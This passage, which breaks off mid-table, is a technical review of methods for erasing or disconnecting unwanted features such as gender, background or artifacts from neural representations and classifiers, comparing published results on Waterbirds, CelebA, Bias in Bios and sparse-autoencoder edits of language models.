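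HSIC is zero exactly when the representation and the attribute are independent, provided the family of functions is suitable. The estimate from n examples is trace(KHLH)/n², where K and L contain the pairwise similarities of the representations and of the attribute values, and multiplying either matrix by H subtracts each row's average.

Obliviator repeats two steps.

1. Train a small network whose output z has a low HSIC with the attribute and a high HSIC with the original representation, with the input to this round and, if they are available, with the task labels.
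2. Find functions of z that have zero covariance with the attribute and covary as strongly as possible with the information to be kept. Their values are the input to the next round.

When Akbari and colleagues tried to do everything in one step with a single network, erasure stalled before it was complete. That experiment also shows that a probe can miss information that is still present. Neural probes predicted the attribute from the single network's output no better than chance, while a support vector machine, another type of nonlinear classifier, was about 80% accurate. After step 2 compressed the same output, the neural probes were about as accurate as the support vector machine had been. The information was already in the uncompressed output, but in a form the neural probes had trouble learning from. Akbari and colleagues therefore report the highest accuracy among ten attackers (three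 neural networks and seven support vector machines).

Measured this way, Obliviator reduced the accuracy of predicting gender or race to about chance on three text datasets. The best earlier method stayed 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. But complete erasure was slow. On frozen BERT representations of the biographies, lowering the accuracy of predicting gender from 99.4% to 70% took 22 seconds, while lowering it from 60% to chance took more than five minutes.

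The loss in task accuracy depends on how strongly the label and the attribute are associated. Akbari and colleagues varied the strength of this association in tweets, with sentiment as the task and race, inferred from dialect, as the attribute. In the 80% column below, 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones are in African-American English. The cells give sentiment accuracy in per cent.

| | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
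|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4 | 75.6 | 74.2 | 72.4 |
| Race accuracy down to 75% | 75.3 | 74.7 | 73.9 | 70.4 |
| Race accuracy down to 65% | 74.8 | 72.9 | 68.8 | 64.1 |
| Race accuracy down to 55% | 74.5 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 57.8 |

Near-complete erasure lowered accuracy by less than one point with balanced data, but by almost 15 points with the strongest association. Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger loss to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of the true dependence. But even a perfect estimate would not eliminate the loss. If the two sentiments are equally common, a classifier whose predictions are independent of race can be at most 70% accurate on data with the 80% skew.

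They also expected erasure to reduce occupation accuracy less in more capable language models, which should separate occupation from gender more cleanly. On the biographies, GPT-2 had about the same trade-off as BERT, and Llama 3.2 1B had a better one. With DeepSeek 7B, when the eraser could use occupation labels, occupation accuracy had fallen only mildly by the time gender prediction reached chance. They conclude that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned and not necessarily a link between occupation and gender in the world. Much of the loss on BERT does seem to come from what BERT learned, but the bound on error rates applies to every model, however capable. Four models are also a small sample for establishing a trend, and the newest is from 2024.

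### An eraser with a decoder

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, argue that a high HSIC is a poor guide to how much information survives, because it depends on the scale of the representation and on the functions considered. They preserve information by reconstruction instead. An encoder turns the representation h into a code z of 512 numbers, and a decoder tries to rebuild h from z and the attribute a. Training minimises

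average ‖h − d(z, a)‖² + λ · HSIC(z, a)

The decoder receives the attribute separately, so z does not need to contain it. After training, z is the erased representation.

Their guarantee assumes that h is a one-to-one function of the attribute and of a remainder u, and that u is independent of the attribute. Suppose that z is independent of the attribute and the decoder rebuilds h perfectly. Then z contains as much information about h as any deterministic function of h that is independent of the attribute. The proof rests on an identity that holds for every such z:

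I(h; z) = H(h | a) − H(h | z, a)

The left side is the information z contains about h, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term on the right does not depend on the encoder. The second is never negative and is zero when reconstruction is perfect.

The guarantee does not ensure that the code remains useful for the task. The bird example meets all of the theorem's conditions, with the background as the attribute and the product c · b as the remainder. The code z = c · b is independent of the background, and a decoder that also receives b can recover the bird as z · b. So z is optimal in the theorem's sense, but a classifier that sees only z still has to guess the bird. In this example, "everything except the background" means whether the bird and background match. Simai and colleagues also acknowledge that the theorem describes an ideal result that training may not reach.

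The method did well on the biographies. The table compares erasers on BERT representations. The first two rows are Saillenfest and Lemberger's own results, and the rest come from Simai and colleagues, who used different probes.

| | Uses occupation labels | Gender accuracy (%) | Occupation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | – | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | no | 55.9 | 65.5 |
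| Obliviator | no | about 56 | about 56 |
| Obliviator | yes | about 56 | about 61 |
| Encoder and decoder | no | about 56 | about 74 |

On DeepSeek representations, the encoder and decoder kept 76.3% occupation accuracy at about 57% gender accuracy, while the two versions of Obliviator kept between 50% and 70% occupation accuracy. The better version therefore improved with the more capable model, as Akbari and colleagues had found, but the worse one did not.

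The evaluation calls for some caution. Simai and colleagues report the best of five training runs for every method. Their main results also use neural probes, the kind that failed to detect the attribute in Obliviator's one-step experiment, although they ran additional probes and a statistical test of dependence.

They also simulated what happens when the remainder is not independent of the attribute. They gave the remainder three coordinates and tied one of them to the attribute with increasing strength. Probes for the attribute stayed at chance throughout, and the two unrelated coordinates remained almost perfectly readable, but the method gradually lost the third. A core feature closely tied to the shortcut risks being lost in the same way.

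### Testing whether the head can still use the feature

Most corrections leave the feature in the representation and are meant to stop the head from using it. Probes cannot show whether this has worked. Lu and Ji tested seven corrections, and on Waterbirds the background remained almost as readable after them as after ordinary training. They also tested CelebA and SpuCoDogs, a set of small and big dogs photographed indoors or outdoors. On average, the probe's accuracy went from 77.6% to 77.4% for gender on CelebA and from 95.1% to 95.2% for the setting on SpuCoDogs.

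They designed the Association Restoration Test (ART) to measure whether the original head still responds to what remains. It has three steps.

1. **Find.** Within class k, subtract the class average μₖ from each representation. Take the difference between the averages of the two attribute groups, and scale it to length 1 to get the direction uₖ. A correction first removes half of each vector's component along the line between the class averages, so that uₖ reflects the attribute more than the label.
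2. **Gate.** Use uₖ only if the two groups are clearly separated along it and each has at least 20 examples.
3. **Restore.** Replace h with h′ = h + β uₖ(uₖ · (h − μₖ)) and give h′ to the original head. With the default β = 2, this triples the distance of each example from its class average along uₖ.

Suppose a head computes c + 0.5b in the bird example. It classifies all four cases correctly, including a waterbird on land, which scores 0.5. The average of b among waterbirds is 0.8, so if we leave out the correction for the label, ART changes b for this image from −1 to −1 + 2 · (−1.8) = −4.6. The score becomes −1.3, and the head predicts a landbird. A head that computes c alone has the same ordinary accuracy, but ART would not change its prediction.

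Lu and Ji used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and averaged their results over five training runs. Besides DFR and group DRO, they tested methods adapted from machine unlearning, which normally makes a network forget chosen examples or classes. One of them, adapted NegGrad+, trains the network to make the attribute unpredictable within each class. As a reference, they trained a network on balanced groups from the start. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent before and after restoration.

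| | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCoDogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.8 → 4.5 | 36.7 → 13.9 | 33.4 → 2.0 |
| Balanced training | 50.3 → 47.3 | 80.6 → 77.9 | 77.4 → 75.2 |
| DFR | 81.3 → 72.1 | 81.7 → 57.2 | 86.0 → 74.6 |
| Group DRO | 64.0 → 55.3 | 82.6 → 58.9 | 85.6 → 74.8 |
| Adapted NegGrad+ | 38.9 → 10.7 | 81.8 → 46.1 | 70.6 → 34.4 |

DFR, balanced training and adapted NegGrad+ look almost equally good on CelebA before restoration. After restoration, DFR drops 24.5 points, balanced training 2.7 and adapted NegGrad+ 35.7. Lu and Ji conclude that some methods disconnect the head from the shortcut, while others leave a connection that ART can reactivate.

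They found similar differences on photographs of skin lesions, after adding date stamps mostly to the melanoma images in the training set. DFR's worst-group accuracy fell by 31.8 points, while balanced training's stayed largely stable.

The effect is specific to the attribute. Across the corrected networks, restoration lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.5 points on Waterbirds, 32.2 on CelebA and 28.3 on SpuCoDogs. Amplifying random directions lowered it by at most 0.1 points on average, and amplifying directions computed from shuffled attribute labels by at most 1.2. Amplifying the direction between the classes lowered it about as much as ART on Waterbirds and SpuCoDogs but barely increased the errors that follow the shortcut, so a fall in worst-group accuracy alone is not enough evidence.

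The size of the drop also depends on choices with no obviously correct value. On CelebA, the average drop grew from 4.2 to 32.2 points as β rose from 0.25 to 2. The drop was 38.7 points without the correction for the label and 1.9 with the full correction, so nearly all of the effect comes from the overlap between the gender direction and the class direction. The head may really use gender through this overlap, in which case removing it could hide a real dependence. The half correction is a compromise between the two. ART, which Lu and Ji call a stress test, also uses the true label to choose the direction, and β = 2 can produce representations unlike those of any real image.

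The size of a drop is also hard to compare across methods. Ordinary training loses only 7.3 points on Waterbirds because it starts at 11.8%, far below the 60% to 75% that other teams report. On CelebA, it loses 22.8 points, about as many as DFR, but DFR ends at 57.2% and ordinary training ends at 13.9%.

DFR's two results on Waterbirds also contradict each other, so at least one of the reported figures must be wrong. Among images whose background conflicts with the bird, the reported share of shortcut errors rises from 17.2% to 55.4%. Because there are only two classes, accuracy on these images must then be 44.6%, and worst-group accuracy can be no higher. But the reported drop in worst-group accuracy leaves it at 72.1%.

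A small drop does not prove safety either, because ART tests only linear directions in the last representation. A nonlinear change, or a change in an earlier layer, might still reactivate the shortcut. ART also needs examples labelled with both class and attribute.

Lu and Ji used the same directions to try to repair a network corrected by adapted NegGrad+. They froze everything except the head, which they retrained on both normal and restored representations. On SpuCoDogs, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.6% to 79.2% on normal images and from 34.4% to 74.8% after restoration. On CelebA, it rose from 46.1% to 71.1% after restoration but fell from 81.8% to 50.6% on normal images. Training the head to resist the amplified attribute can therefore make the classifier worse on normal images, which are the kind it will receive in use.

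### When disconnecting the head is enough

If a developer deploys a classifier unchanged, disconnecting a feature from the head is a better aim than deleting it from the representation, because only the predictions matter. If the head already ignores the background, deleting the background from the representation would not make the classifier more robust. In the bird example, it would lower accuracy from 100% to at most 60%.

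If a shortcut is only disconnected, a new head fitted to the original biased data gives it its old weight again. Linear erasure only partly prevents this, since refitting the occupation classifier after LEACE brought back much of the gender gap on the biographies. Anyone who publishes a representation for others to build on has a much stronger reason to delete the feature.

Even after a complete deletion, further training of the whole network can make it compute the background again, because the earlier layers still receive the image. The developer therefore has to repeat the erasure or remove the correlation from the new training data.

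Privacy requires deleting the feature, because the data's owner wants to protect the attribute itself. This concern motivated He and colleagues' X-ray experiment. A hospital that shares representations for detecting collapsed lungs may also reveal which patients have a chest tube. A recipient who knows this for some patients can train a classifier to infer it for the rest, whether or not the hospital's own classification head uses the tube feature.

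A check that tests the representation alone can miss this leak. After LEACE, an attacker with only the representation predicted the tube with an AUC of 0.804, below the 0.886 achieved from the diagnosis alone, so the representation seemed to reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis. But an attacker who had both could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, where the diagnosis alone doesn't help. Another proposed defence, which subtracts the average difference between patients with and without a tube, made this leakage worse than in the unprotected representations.

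Even complete independence would not stop an attacker who knows the label, because guarding an attribute overall conflicts with guarding it within each class. In the bird example, anyone who knows that the bird is a waterbird can read the background exactly from c · b. A hospital that shares diagnoses along with its representations therefore has to erase information about the tube within each diagnosis, and do so in a way that withstands nonlinear attackers. He and colleagues do not offer a method that does both, and suggest restricting access to the data instead.

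The eraser must also be impossible to undo. Simai and colleagues tested this on the internal states of the language model Qwen2.5 7B. Probes could predict from these states whether a prompt was toxic with 86.8% accuracy. An invertible linear transformation that matches the averages and covariances of toxic and non-toxic states lowered the accuracy to 71.3%. But anyone who knows the transformation can reverse it, and when the researchers did so, new probes reached 84.9%. Their own method passes each state through the 512-number code and has no inverse, so accuracy stayed at 77.1%.

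## How can a trained image classifier be edited so that it ignores a feature?

A developer can make a trained classifier ignore a feature by adding a layer that cancels it, retraining the later layers not to use it, or changing or removing weights. Most of these edits begin by finding where the network represents the feature.

### Which direction stands for the feature

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced *concept activation vectors* (CAVs), which represent a concept as a direction in a layer's representation. The concept can be anything with available examples, such as stripes or a band-aid, even if it was not a training label. The CAV is usually the weight vector of a linear classifier trained to separate images with the concept from images without it.

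The weight vector of a linear classifier trained to detect a concept is good for detecting it, but adding the concept to an image generally moves the representation in a different direction. Suppose two coordinates describe a photograph of a skin lesion. A band-aid adds 1 to the first coordinate, and the lighting adds the same varying amount n to both, so the representation is h = (t + n, n), where t is 1 with a band-aid and 0 without. The difference between the coordinates is t, so the ideal classifier has weights (1, −1), using the second coordinate to cancel the lighting. But adding a band-aid moves the representation along (1, 0), not (1, −1).

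Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call the classifier's weights a *filter* and the direction of change a *pattern*. They compute the pattern as

v = Cov(h, t) / Var(t)

which for a two-valued concept is the difference between the two average representations. In the example this gives (1, 0), because the lighting averages out. Mean Projection removes the same kind of direction.

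To test the pattern and the filter, Pahde and colleagues inserted artifacts into images and recorded the direction in which the representation changed. In every convolutional layer of VGG-16, an older image network, the pattern was closer to this true direction on all three datasets, although the filter better separated images with the artifact from those without it. Filters also depend on the scale of each coordinate and on the strength of the weight penalty. Pahde and colleagues still recommend filters for detecting concepts.

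Delzer and Bender explain that the images used to compute a CAV should all come from one class. Otherwise the pattern also includes part of the core feature, as in the four-case bird example.

### Cancelling the direction

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, proposed a family of corrections called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). The projective version, P-ClArC, inserts a fixed layer that replaces each representation h with

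h′ = h − v(v·h) + v(v·z)

P-ClArC uses a layer that replaces each image representation's component along v with v·z, where v is the artifact's concept activation vector (CAV), scaled to length 1, and z is the average representation of images without the artifact. If the next layer is a linear head with weights w and bias b, this is equivalent to changing the weights to w − v(v·w) and the bias to b + (v·w)(v·z). P-ClArC needs no further training, only a sample of images labelled for the artifact.

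In the band-aid example, with average lighting set to zero, removing the pattern direction (1, 0) turns every image into (0, n), which no longer depends on the band-aid. Removing the filter direction instead gives (n + t/2, n + t/2), which leaves half of the band-aid's effect in the first coordinate and adds the other half to the second.

In this example, P-ClArC changes clean images from (n, n) to (0, n) even with the right direction, so a head that read the lighting from the first coordinate would lose it. Anders and colleagues acknowledge that the method makes a "strong assumption", that all other concepts lie in directions perpendicular to v. LEACE, which measures along the filter and subtracts along the pattern, would preserve the lighting information by returning (n, n) plus a constant.

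Features such as gender raise another difficulty because neither value is the clean one, so Delzer and Bender picked one to treat as clean. If that value is female, P-ClArC sets the gender feature of every face to the average for women, and the original head classifies the face from the edited representation.

### Penalising sensitivity to the direction

The right-reason version, RR-ClArC, leaves the representation alone and retrains the layers after it. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, in *From Hope to Safety* (2024), add a penalty to the usual classification loss:

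λ · (∇ₕ[m·f(h)] · v)²

The function f computes the class scores from h, ∇ₕ is the gradient with respect to h, and the vector m has one entry per class. The penalty is large when a small step along v would change the scores. For a linear head with a single score, it is λ(w·v)², which penalizes the weight that the head gives to the artifact. All layers up to h stay frozen.

The penalty can be useless if its direction is wrong. In the band-aid example, a head with weights (1, 1) has zero gradient along the filter direction (1, −1), so its penalty is zero, yet a band-aid raises its score by 1. With the pattern direction (1, 0), the penalty is zero only if the head gives the first coordinate zero weight. Even with the right direction, the penalty limits only the effect of small steps around the training images. A real artifact moves the representation farther, and nonlinear layers might still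 change the output.

Dreyer and colleagues tested RR-ClArC on four datasets with three networks, computing v as a pattern. When they added an artifact to images, the pattern's cosine similarity with the average change in representation was over 0.9, compared with less than 0.6 for classifier weights. In three of the datasets they had planted the artifact in one class only:

- extra brightness in hand X-rays, where the task is to estimate the age of the bones;
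- a message hidden in the least significant bits of skin-lesion images from the ISIC collection;
- a timestamp on ImageNet photographs.

The fourth artifact was natural: in CelebA, people with collars are rarely blond.

The table gives ResNet-18's percentage accuracy, first on clean test images and then on images with the artifact. For CelebA, the first figure is for the ordinary test set and the second is for the images in it with collars. RRR is an older method that penalises sensitivity to marked regions of the image. A-ClArC is the ClArC variant that adds the artifact to representations from all classes and continues training.

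| | Original | RRR | P-ClArC | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 75.1 / 46.3 | 74.5 / 47.9 | 75.0 / 70.7 | 74.8 / 57.4 | 71.1 / 74.2 |
| ISIC | 81.8 / 56.8 | 78.7 / 61.1 | 60.8 / 59.9 | 77.1 / 65.0 | 78.5 / 71.2 |
| ImageNet | 66.7 / 52.9 | 66.4 / 59.1 | 67.0 / 61.7 | 65.0 / 63.3 | 66.5 / 64.0 |
| CelebA | 96.8 / 58.3 | 95.5 / 74.7 | 96.5 / 64.4 | 96.1 / 62.9 | 95.8 / 75.3 |

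RR-ClArC had the highest accuracy on images with the artifact in eleven of the twelve combinations of network and dataset, and tied for the highest in the other. It lowered accuracy on clean images by up to 5.5 percentage points. RRR hardly helped with brightness, which has no region to mark.

P-ClArC was inconsistent. It nearly matched RR-ClArC in several cases, but on ISIC it reduced the clean-image score of EfficientNet-B0, a compact image network, from 84.2% to 19.7%. The direction probably also carried information that the classifier needed, and P-ClArC doesn't let the later layers adjust. RR-ClArC lets them adjust through fine-tuning, which took about 20% longer than ordinary training on VGG-16.

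RR-ClArC can also correct a single class by setting m to 1 for that class and 0 for the others. The ImageNet timestamp was a shortcut for recognizing the tench, a fish, but similar features are legitimate evidence for a digital clock. P-ClArC and A-ClArC suppressed the timestamp for every class and noticeably lowered accuracy on clocks and related classes. RR-ClArC did not noticeably lower accuracy on those classes when it was applied only to the tench.

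The evidence is weaker for natural artifacts, which are harder to study than planted ones. Pahde and colleagues applied RR-ClArC to the band-aids that occur naturally in ISIC images, and measured the share of a heatmap of the network's evidence that fell on the band-aid. On VGG-16, this share dropped from 0.51 to 0.31 when they used the pattern as the direction, and to between 0.43 and 0.50 when they used various classifiers' weights. On ResNet-18, it stayed at 0.26 whichever direction they used. Delzer and Bender have since compared P-ClArC and RR-ClArC independently, on much scarcer data.

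### Changing a single weight

*Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that edits just one weight per class in the classifier's head. The method treats the spurious feature as a "fictitious class" hidden within the real ones and adapts a technique for making a network forget a class.

1. Copy the network, give the copy a new head that predicts the spurious feature (water or land, for instance), and train only that head.
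2. Score each connection in the new head. The score multiplies the connection's total activation and total gradient for the fictitious class, and favours connections whose activation is specific to few classes.
3. Take the connection with the highest score and change the corresponding weight wⱼ in the original head to wⱼ′ = −(‖w‖² − wⱼ² + 1)/wⱼ.

The formula makes the new decision boundary perpendicular to the old one. This is usually too drastic, so the method moves only part of the way from wⱼ to wⱼ′, to r·wⱼ′ + (1 − r)·wⱼ, with the rate r between 0 and 1.

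Algebra suggests that the edit can reverse the sign of a feature's weight instead of disconnecting the feature. The weight reaches zero when r = wⱼ²/(‖w‖² + 1), and any higher rate reverses its sign. With weights (2, 1), for example, r = 2/3 changes the 2 to zero, and the full edit changes it to −1. In a head with 2,048 weights per class, one weight normally makes up a tiny share of ‖w‖², so even a small r reverses it. The best rates were 13 for Waterbirds and 65 for CelebA, apparently in per cent. At those rates, the edited coordinate probably counts against the background, offsetting the evidence for the background that the head still takes from other coordinates. This offset could fail on images where those coordinates vary in different proportions.

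The benchmark results are still strong. In the MetaShift task, a classifier must tell cats from dogs. The training images show cats with sofas and beds and dogs with benches and bikes, while the test images show both animals with shelves. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| | Ordinary training | Single-weight edit | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 75.3 | 93.2 | 92.9 |
| CelebA | 48.8 | 84.9 | 88.3 |
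| MetaShift | 62.1 | 78.3 | 72.8 |

The method relies on group labels, although Hakemi and colleagues list it as needing none. The copy's head has to learn the spurious feature from labelled examples, and for CelebA these were gender labels for 202,599 images, more than the whole training set. Choosing r also requires labelled examples of every group, because Hakemi and colleagues watch for the point where the worst group stops improving or another group becomes the worst.

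### Removing neurons

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether a biased network already contains a less biased one. Its method, Bias-Invariant Subnetwork Extraction (BISE), switches off whole neurons or filters without changing the remaining weights.

Each unit gets a trainable number gᵢ, and the network keeps the unit's output if gᵢ ≥ 0 and sets it to zero otherwise. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so training substitutes the gradient of a smooth curve. The numbers gᵢ minimise

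reweighted classification loss + γ · I(b̂; b)

The first term weights each group inversely to its size. With ten classes and a biased feature that matches the label in 99% of images, a matching image gets a weight of about 0.1 and a non-matching image gets 90. In the other term, I is the mutual information between the true values of the biased feature b and the predictions b̂ of a second head, which keeps learning to predict b from the pruned representation. Lowering I makes the feature harder to extract from the representation.

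The table shows accuracy in per cent on test data without the correlation, except for CivilComments, where it shows worst-group accuracy. In BiasedMNIST the spurious feature is the background colour of a digit, and in Corrupted-CIFAR10 it is a type of image corruption. The percentages in the first column give the share of training images that follow the shortcut.

| | Original | BISE | BISE, then fine-tuning |
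|---|---|---|---|
| BiasedMNIST, 99% | 88.9 | 96.1 | 98.1 |
| BiasedMNIST, 99.7% | 66.1 | 90.8 | 95.9 |
| Corrupted-CIFAR10, 95% | 47.2 | 55.4 | 57.2 |
| Corrupted-CIFAR10, 99% | 26.9 | 23.1 | 42.4 |
| CelebA | 76.5 | 89.7 | 91.8 |
| CivilComments | 59.6 | 80.4 | 81.0 |

Pruning alone was therefore often enough. On CelebA, it also removed two thirds of the parameters and more than half of the computation. It did not help on Corrupted-CIFAR10 at 99%, where the results varied widely between runs. De Moura Matos and colleagues point out that the method can work only if the original network contains a less biased subnetwork.

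Most of the gain comes from the group weights. On BiasedMNIST at 99%, pruning with the ordinary loss reached 91.9%, adding the weights raised this to 96.0%, and adding the information penalty raised it to 96.1%. The penalty mainly made the network smaller. BISE therefore depends on knowing the biased feature for every training image, much as group DRO does, though guessed labels also worked fairly well. With labels taken from the predictions of a second network trained for a single epoch, BISE reached 87.5% on CelebA, averaged over the three best runs.

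BISE does not need balanced training data, but some of its results rely on a validation set to choose the best mask. On CivilComments, using the last mask instead gave 67.9%, 12.5 points lower. The search also takes a fair amount of compute, since the masks train for 100 epochs with the published settings.

### Removing background components from CLIP

The edits described so far require examples of the feature. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) instead locate the feature using a network's weights and a verbal description. They work with CLIP, a pair of networks that map images and texts to vectors in a shared space. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing the image's vector with the vectors of the class names.

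CLIP's image network contains *attention heads*, which copy information between parts of the image. A matrix W determines what each head copies, and singular value decomposition splits it into separate components:

W = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Component i measures how much of the direction uᵢ is present at one place, multiplies that amount by σᵢ, and writes the result along the direction vᵢ at another place. Setting σᵢ to zero removes the component and leaves the others unchanged.

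The output directions vᵢ can be projected into the space that images share with texts, so words can describe them. For each direction, an algorithm searches a dictionary of 1.35 million phrases for a few whose vectors add up to roughly that direction, favoring phrases that are similar in meaning. For one component, the phrases included "ocean beach", "surf culture" and "southern california". GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, then rated from 1 to 5 how closely each description relates to backgrounds or locations. Gentile and colleagues did this for all 4,096 components in the last four layers and deleted those rated 3 or higher.

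The edit raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 47.9% to 70.6%, and its overall accuracy from 73.5% to 82.7%. Deleting the same number of components at random lowered worst-group accuracy to 45.1%. The finer edit improves only slightly on an earlier method that deletes whole attention heads, which reached 68.0% worst-group accuracy. The result is far below the 90% or more achieved by methods that use labelled bird images, but this edit used no bird images. The edited CLIP is probably also worse at recognising places, which Waterbirds does not measure.

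The same procedure was much less effective against unsafe content. Gentile and colleagues searched a mixed collection with unsafe queries and counted how often the matching safe item was among the top ten results. Deleting or reversing the components linked to violence, nudity and similar themes raised this rate from 29.3% to 29.5% for text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% for image queries. A version of CLIP trained for safety reached 46.3% and 62.3%.

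### When the feature has no separate place, or no name

All these edits assume that little else depends on the direction, weight or set of components that represents the feature. Hakemi and colleagues found that this assumption can fail when they edited a network that classifies digits as even or odd. They could remove its ability to classify almost any single digit without much harm to its performance on the others, but they couldn't do this for the 3, which they suspect shares too many features with the 8.

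Removing several shortcuts at once is harder than removing one. De Moura Matos and colleagues tried BISE on digits with two background colours, each correlated with the label. Average accuracy across the groups rose only from 58.2% to 60.3%, and accuracy on images where both colours were misleading rose from 5.2% to 7.7%. Fine-tuning afterwards raised the average to 70.6%, but accuracy on images with two misleading colours reached only 13.7%.

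Someone also has to know which feature to remove. Anders and colleagues search for candidates with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). For each image, SpRAy computes a heatmap of the pixels that contributed to the classifier's decision. It then groups similar heatmaps and ranks the classes by how clearly their groups separate. A person looks at the groups and judges whether any of them reflects a shortcut. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy works poorly with complex features and very small minority groups.

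A verbal search like the one in CLIP needs no heatmaps, but it can find only what a phrase describes. Language-model researchers more often use sparse autoencoders, which learn the components from data. Neither heatmaps nor verbal search is well suited to finding something like the message hidden in the ISIC images, because it is spread over the whole picture, people can hardly see it, and nobody would think to look for it by name.

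## How are unwanted features switched off in language models and reward models?

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) breaks a language model's internal representation into features that a person can look through, so nobody has to name the shortcut in advance. It rewrites a vector h as

h = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(h) vᵢ + ε(h)

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, the activation fᵢ(h) measures how strongly feature i is present, b is a constant, and ε(h) is the part of h that the SAE fails to reproduce. The dictionary contains many more features than h has coordinates, but training keeps nearly all activations at zero for any given input. Switching off feature i means setting fᵢ to zero, which subtracts fᵢ(h)vᵢ from h. This edit changes only the representations in which the feature is active, whereas a projection such as LEACE changes almost every representation.

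### SHIFT: a person chooses the features

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) developed SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) for training data in which the shortcut always predicts the label. They kept only male professors and female nurses from the Bias in Bios biographies, so gender and profession both predicted the label perfectly. They then trained a linear classifier on representations from Pythia-70M, a small language model. DFR could not balance the groups because the data contained no female professors or male nurses.

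SHIFT corrects the classifier in four steps.

1. Find the features that drive the classifier. A feature's effect is the change in the classifier's loss m when its activation goes to zero. Measuring this separately for every feature would take too long, so SHIFT estimates it as −fᵢ · ∂m/∂fᵢ, averaging the gradient over ten points between zero and fᵢ. Across all layers, 67 features had a large enough effect to keep.
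2. Have a person judge each of these features. The person sees the passages of ordinary web text that activate the feature most, and the words whose probability changes most without it. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. One of them, for example, promoted female-associated language in biographies of women.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If accuracy has suffered, retrain the head on the same biased biographies.

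The table gives percentage accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the prediction matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female, so a classifier that ignores gender scores about 50. Concept bottleneck probing is an earlier method whose classifier uses only a representation's similarity to a list of concept vectors.

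| | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 SAE features chosen using balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen using balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

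The first two columns show accuracy on typical biographies (male professors and female nurses) and untypical ones (female professors and male nurses). The original classifier was right about 99% of the typical biographies and 24% of the untypical ones. After SHIFT, these figures were about 93% and 85%, and after retraining they were 95% and 91%.

Retraining after SHIFT did not bring the gender shortcut back, even though gender predicted every label in the retraining data. But refitting the occupation classifier after LEACE restored much of the gender gap. These results show that refitting on biased data is not always harmful. They do not show that SHIFT removes gender more thoroughly than LEACE, because the two experiments used different tasks and measures.

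Choosing features by human judgement also worked better than choosing them automatically with access to balanced labels. Switching off the 55 features with the largest effect on gender prediction gave the same average accuracy as SHIFT, but worst-group accuracy was 13 points lower. Some of those features probably also carried information about profession, and a person inspecting them would have kept them.

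Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove unintended signals without knowing beforehand what they are. Their experiment only partly tests this, because they had built the gender shortcut into the data themselves. Gender is also easy to recognise in a list of passages that activate a feature, unlike the hidden message in the skin-lesion images.

### Features or neurons

One could apply SHIFT's four steps to individual neurons instead of autoencoder features. Marks and colleagues tried this but gave up because they could interpret essentially none of the neurons and so could not tell which to remove. Even when they used balanced labels to choose the neurons, removing 55 of them raised worst-group accuracy only from 24.4% to 41.5%.

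That second result may be due more to removing only 55 neurons than to using neurons rather than SAE features. In a separate experiment on grammar, the team needed fewer than 100 SAE features to account for most of Pythia-70M's performance, but about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. If gender information is spread over a similar number of neurons, removing 55 would leave most of it in place.

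The evidence against neurons therefore comes from one very small model and one budget. SHIFT requires units that a person can judge and that keep the shortcut mostly separate from the core feature. If a model's neurons met these conditions, they would be the better choice. They come with the model, so there is no dictionary to train, no unexplained remainder ε and no dependence on how the dictionary's training turned out.

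Setting SAE features to zero leaves the remainder, ε(h), unchanged. Any part of the shortcut in ε(h) therefore remains after the edit, and nobody can inspect it. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained, ε(h) made up 1% to 15% of the variance of the representation.

### A faster search, and larger models

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, replace SHIFT's gradient-based search with a sparse regression. Their method, CircuitLasso, takes the SAE activations z at one layer and predicts the label y from them by minimising

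L(y, a·z) + λ Σⱼ |aⱼ|

The penalty sets most coefficients aⱼ to zero. A person reads the features with the largest remaining coefficients, picks out those related to gender and switches them off. The search needs only one forward pass through the language model to record the activations, and no gradients through the model.

CircuitLasso took 36.5 seconds on Pythia-70M, compared with 257.6 for SHIFT, and 107.4 seconds on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 908.4. These times exclude the time a person spends reading the selected features. On Pythia, CircuitLasso selected 41 features and SHIFT selected 49, so at one minute per feature the reading would take 41 or 49 minutes, while the computation takes less than five minutes with either method. CircuitLasso's speed therefore matters more for larger models and repeated searches than for a single correction.

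The experiments also tested SHIFT on the same task with larger models. Each cell shows profession accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in per cent. Sparse probing fits a classifier to a small number of SAE features.

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
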